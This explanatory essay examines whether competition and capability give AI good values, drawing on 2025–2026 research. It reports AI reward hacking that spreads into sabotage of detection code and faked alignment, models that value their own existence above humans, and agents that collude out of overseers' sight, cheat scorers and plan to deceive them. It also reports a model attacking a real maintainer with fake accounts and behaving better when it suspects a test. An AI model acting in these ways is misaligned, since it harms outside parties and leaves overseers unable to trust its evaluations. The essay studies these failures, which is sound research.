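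Carlsmith borrows the term "strategy-stealing" from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The strategy-stealing assumption is that good agents are at no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for the others. A utilitarian can gather resources just as ruthlessly as a paperclip maximizer and use them differently at the end. If the assumption is true, competition doesn't favour bad values over good ones.

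Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Nobody who had a use for the galaxy would do that, not even the paperclip maximizer. An agreement to slow down won't help, because the locust wants to burn things. In the race for the 100 galaxies, the utilitarian and the paperclip maximizer can both gain from a deal, but neither has anything to offer a locust.

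Good agents may have other handicaps. They may refuse to lie, or to use a strategy that causes a lot of suffering. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, and they may spend effort making sure that their successors share their values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. Each handicap comes from what the agent values, so the agent can't get rid of it by copying its rivals without giving up some of what it was competing for.

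How much locusts matter depends partly on physics. If a settled galaxy can easily defend itself, locusts can take only what nobody has claimed yet. One person who replied to the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in most respects, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The figure is a guess, but it shows that the problem can be serious even if locusts would probably fail.

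Carlsmith also asked whether a world of locusts would be as bleak as it sounds. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. If consciousness comes with any mind that can reflect on itself, they would be conscious, and their world might be varied and full of change. He doubted that they would be kind to anyone weaker. He thought unlimited competition could plausibly end very badly, so people shouldn't simply let it happen.

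But he found the remedy frightening too. To keep locusts from ever becoming powerful, somebody would have to control who may create new minds, settle new places or build weapons. He compared this to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Bostrom's singleton, with its tax on outsourcing, might turn out much less benign than Bostrom described, and then nobody could compete with it.

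### Conditions that people can check

Millidge gives one historical example of good values winning. Liberal societies let people with different beliefs work together, and they outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He wonders whether some equivalent might attract AI minds. Carlsmith warns against relying on this kind of evidence, because a century or so of human politics is a small sample of the possible arrangements. Every government in that sample also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight.

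Whether competition between states will protect their citizens therefore depends on the conditions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Liam Patell, of the research organization GovAI, used evolutionary game theory to argue that stable outcomes that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, for example when only two states are competing. Such a result is more useful than a general law about competition because people can check how many states are competing.

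The claim that survives the objections to Millidge is that competition can produce things we value under certain conditions. This claim doesn't infer that something is good because it won, since we judge the products of competition by our own standards. People can check most of the conditions for a particular group of AI systems. They can find out whether any member could take what the others own and then do without them, whether the humans involved supply anything the AIs need, whether those humans can leave or retaliate, and who is worse off when the AIs cooperate.

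Ordinary tests of AI often miss the effects of competition, because they measure one system against a fixed set of problems. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Rival booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go hungry outside half-empty restaurants. Every system does its own job perfectly, so testing each one separately would reveal nothing wrong. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing each system alongside others that adapt to it.

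Motives are harder to check than payoffs, but testers could try to check them with the trading game. They can change the game so that the stronger system no longer benefits from cooperating, give it a chance to seize the mine when it has no reason to fear the consequences, and see whether it does. The system must not realise that it is being tested, since a system that only wanted to pass would also leave the mine alone.

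## What language models have shown, 2025–2026

Many arguments about the values of advanced AI concern machines that nobody has built. Since 2025, researchers have been able to check parts of these arguments on language models, which are trained to predict the next word in large amounts of human writing, then trained further to be useful to people. A language model can score well on an objective, such as passing a set of software tests. It can know what people call good, and show this by answering moral questions sensibly. It can also act on that knowledge while doing another task. Anyone who expects capable models to be good must assume that high scores and moral knowledge lead to good conduct.

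### Values learned from text

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argued that language models can't acquire human knowledge without acquiring human values too. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. No mind can examine every possible course of action, so a useful intelligence needs some way of picking out what is relevant.
2. In animals, values do this job. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.
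3. Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, by learning which continuations of a text are plausible.
4. People mostly write things that their readers find morally acceptable, so the plausible continuations are mostly decent ones.
5. So language models learn values together with knowledge, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "wrong". Heylighen thinks a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible will never propose using human flesh as a raw material, even if it has the information to do so, because nothing people have written makes this a plausible next step.

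Heylighen also thinks models have no drive to survive or dominate, since they don't have to keep themselves alive and developers select them for being useful. But being useful to someone is functional goodness. He acknowledges that the same selection makes models flatter their users, and that some users have become psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their delusions.

Even if lines 1 to 4 are true, line 5 overstates what follows. A model trained on the writings of a cruel society would presumably learn cruel values by the same mechanism, and might be just as good at chemistry. This is what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. Heylighen's argument is better understood as a claim about which values *today's* models are likely to have, given what people have trained them on. As such, it makes some predictions:

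- Models that learn from human text will give ethical answers by default.
- Models that reason better will also reason better about morality.
- Ethical values will filter the steps a model takes towards a goal, as well as its final answers.
- Pressure to maximize a single measure will lead a model to exploit loopholes in it.
- A single-minded maximizer won't get far, because it faces an impossible search.

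Heylighen allowed for exceptions to the third prediction. He wrote that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and that developers need to train models not to do such things.

### The impossible search

The last prediction depends on how many possibilities a maximizer would have to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to examine 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences to cover every possible game. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions. A paperclip maximizer that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and the concrete rot that might follow from replacing termite-eaten wood. Heylighen concludes that no amount of computing power would let it consider them all.

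This is a good argument against a machine that literally finds the best of all possible plans, but his own chess example shows why it doesn't rule out a dangerous machine. Chess programs aim only to win, and they can't examine 10<sup>88</sup> games either, yet they beat every human player. They have learned which moves are worth examining, and that depends on how a move affects the game.

Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and that a machine acting in the real one needs a much broader sense of relevance, which it can learn only from people. That may be true, but the machine can learn what people care about without caring about it too. A burglar can use his knowledge that people treasure their jewellery and dislike finding strangers in their homes to decide which drawers to open and when to break in.

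### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported evidence about how models represent good and bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further), which OpenAI had already trained to behave well, on about 6,000 examples in which someone asks for code and gets code with security holes that the answer doesn't mention. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

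They also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever would write it.

Researchers disagree about what happened inside the models. Giordani (2025) suggested in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the fine-tuning had worn away earlier training. He compared three versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: one that had learned only to predict text, one with further training to behave well, and one fine-tuned on insecure code after that. He measured the probability each version assigned to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The well-behaved version assigned it a much lower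 probability than the other two, which gave similar results. After the words "I wish I could", the well-behaved version favoured continuations like "help", while the likely continuations for the other two included "control" and "erase".

If Giordani is right, this counts against Heylighen's first prediction, because the version that had learned only from text wasn't especially decent. The good behaviour came from the later training. (A model that finds a nasty sentence fairly probable needn't produce it often, so the evidence isn't conclusive.)

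The erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in models that had never had any safety training. They also found patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to kinds of character. One, which they called a toxic persona, most strongly influenced whether a model became misaligned. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

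*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this explanation. It reports that fine-tuning on any of four unrelated kinds of bad data uses the same set of internal patterns, which the model already had. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced it.

The patterns seem to come from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates these patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Heylighen is therefore probably right that models get values from text, but line 4 of his argument leaves out much of literature, including crime novels,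 which a model can't learn to predict without learning how murderers talk.

Some people find Betley's result hopeful because if bad behaviours go together, good ones may too, and training a model to be good in a few ways might make it good in many. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one". They accept that such a correlation could make relatively weak AIs more useful than they had expected, but give two reasons why it wouldn't make a superintelligence safe.

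One reason is that the model's idea of goodness is probably only roughly right. They cite an older model, Llama 2, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. Such a mistake is harmless in a chatbot but might be disastrous in a superintelligence that pursued the same idea of goodness as far as it could. Their other reason is that having a concept of goodness doesn't mean being motivated by it. Betley's models presumably still had the concept after their fine-tuning.

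The bundle shows that good traits in these models tend to occur together, but it doesn't show that they occur with intelligence. If anything, the experiment supports the orthogonality thesis, since a small amount of extra training gave a capable model much worse values, and a few hundred examples could reverse the change.

### What models learn from cheating

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied bad behaviour that training itself rewards. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, as in plan C.

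Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the test program quit early and report success. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training in which these tricks worked. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to do things that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

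Ordinary safety training, which uses conversations like those people have with chatbots, only partly repaired the model. It behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned when it worked on longer tasks by itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread. As with the insecure code, what the model learned from an action seems to have depended on what the action implied about the kind of agent that would do it.

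The study supports Heylighen's prediction about loopholes. It also finds that exploiting them can damage the values a model has learned from text, which he didn't predict. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful misalignment, depending on how researchers design the training environment.

### Consistent preferences

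A model could have values in a more demanding sense than producing good or bad answers if its choices were consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by writing 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which state they would prefer from pairs of these descriptions. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

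They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Since models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

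Larger models were more decisive, and a utility function fitted their choices better. They also had fewer cycles like the one between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, whereas the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

As the models grew, their preferences became more coherent, but coherent preferences needn't be good, and some were still bad. In some cases, models valued their own existence or wellbeing above that of humans, and some had preferences directed against particular people, even though developers had already trained these models to behave acceptably.

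We should be careful about calling these preferences values, because the models only had to answer "A" or "B". A model might choose consistently on such a test because it has learned a consistent picture of what an AI assistant would say, without that picture affecting what it does when given a task. The test is still useful, because it can reveal a disturbing pattern that a developer should look into. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that developers can change the pattern. Training a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, including in situations that weren't part of the training.

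### Moral tests and capability

Heylighen's second prediction was that better reasoning brings better moral reasoning. He cites studies supporting this, and others in which recent chatbots reached the highest stages of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning. The scale's six stages run from wanting to avoid punishment to following universal ethical principles.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on those stages. Nearly all of the 13 models it examined used the language of stages 5 and 6, whatever their size or design, and their stage barely varied between dilemmas. People, by contrast, mostly develop through the lower stages first, and many never reach the top. Some of the models also gave a high-minded justification and then chose an action that didn't fit it. Such language is evidently easy to learn from text, so it is weak evidence of how well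 a model reasons.

A more demanding test, *MoReBench* (2025), scores the steps of a model's reasoning about a moral problem as well as its conclusion. The models it tested averaged 85.1% on avoiding harmful outcomes and 64.9% on logical reasoning, their lowest score. Their scores on popular tests of mathematics, programming and general ability did little to predict their moral scores. The mid-sized model did best on the regular version of the test in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and the smallest did best in the Claude 4 family.

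*MoReBench* compared only fairly capable models, so its results don't show that capability makes no difference. A model too weak to follow the question would surely do worse. Low scores may also reflect how testers ask the questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that models match or exceed human experts at identifying and weighing the morally relevant facts in a case, and that even some smaller models do well when the test gives them a better chance to show this ability.

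It seems that moral knowledge improves with capability up to a point, and that current models are past that point for most ordinary cases. This is good evidence that a superintelligence would know what people call good, but weaker evidence that it would discover moral truths people have missed, because experts write the answers used to grade models. These tests also don't measure what a model does when nobody has asked it a moral question.

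### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

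In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have made an honest mistake. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the incident with simulated responses and no internet access, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. They stopped the task just before the attack and added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly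 about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

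This is the clearest evidence so far that a language model can know what people call wrong and do it anyway. It also shows why Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer couldn't settle how such a system would behave. (A strong internalist could say that Mythos 5 never sincerely judged the attack to be wrong, but that would be no help to the maintainer.)

Its reasoning during the task was also biased. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although any human programmer who uses such assistants might have written them. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, we would expect some of its mistakes to support the opposite conclusion. In many other runs, the models attacked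 without considering harm at all. Depending on the model, they reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack.

This counts against Heylighen's third prediction, that ethical values filter each step of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to answering questions, though they didn't test this. Their suggestion would fit what MacDiarmid and colleagues found when they tried to repair a cheating model with conversations.

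### Learning how the scorer works

A larger incident happened at OpenAI the same month. In a test, agents (models that work on a task by themselves, often for hours or days) had to exploit software flaws and prove they had done so by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes what the agents did next.

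About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag this way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

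The incident counts against Heylighen's last prediction. The agents pursued a narrow aim in an open-ended environment without getting stuck listing every possible obstacle. They tried different approaches, shared what worked and dropped what didn't. Heylighen could fairly point out that they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. But an AI can do harm while pursuing a goal it doesn't reach, as the attack on Hugging Face shows.

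These agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake, but their behaviour has other possible explanations. As Turner argued about reward, training a system for a score doesn't guarantee that it will want that score. The agents may have learned to finish any task by any available means, or other agents may have drawn them in. METR found that they had a general inclination to help their "peers". Some sabotaged their chances on their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group.

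That inclination also bears on the hope that competing AIs will develop good values by learning to cooperate. The agents divided up work, warned newcomers about mistakes and made sacrifices for one another, all in order to cheat. Unlike Mythos 5, which often failed to consider harm, many of them recognised during the task that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours beforehand still joined the attack. At least one agent with the same training and in the same circumstances refused because it judged the activity to be malicious.

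### Better behaved or more suspicious

Newer Claude models attacked less when AISI replayed its incident, and Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all. But the newer models' reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often, and models that suspect a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

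Suppose, for example, that a model makes no attacks in 100 test runs. If its true attack rate were above about 3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of this result. But suppose the model suspected a test in 80 of those runs, and never attacks when it does. Then only the other 20 runs show how it would act unobserved, and by the same standard they are compatible with an attack rate of up to about 14%. Researchers can look separately at the runs in which a model voices no suspicion, but it might have suspicions it doesn't voice.

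If better training explains most of the improvement, that would be good news, because developers could make models behave better on long tasks as well as in conversation. It wouldn't show that intelligence leads to goodness, because the newer models had different training as well as greater abilities, and their developers were trying to make them behave well. To separate the two, researchers would have to make models more capable without also training them to be good, and see whether their conduct improved. Betley and MacDiarmid did something close to the reverse when they changed a model's training without trying to change its intelligence, and its conduct became much worse.
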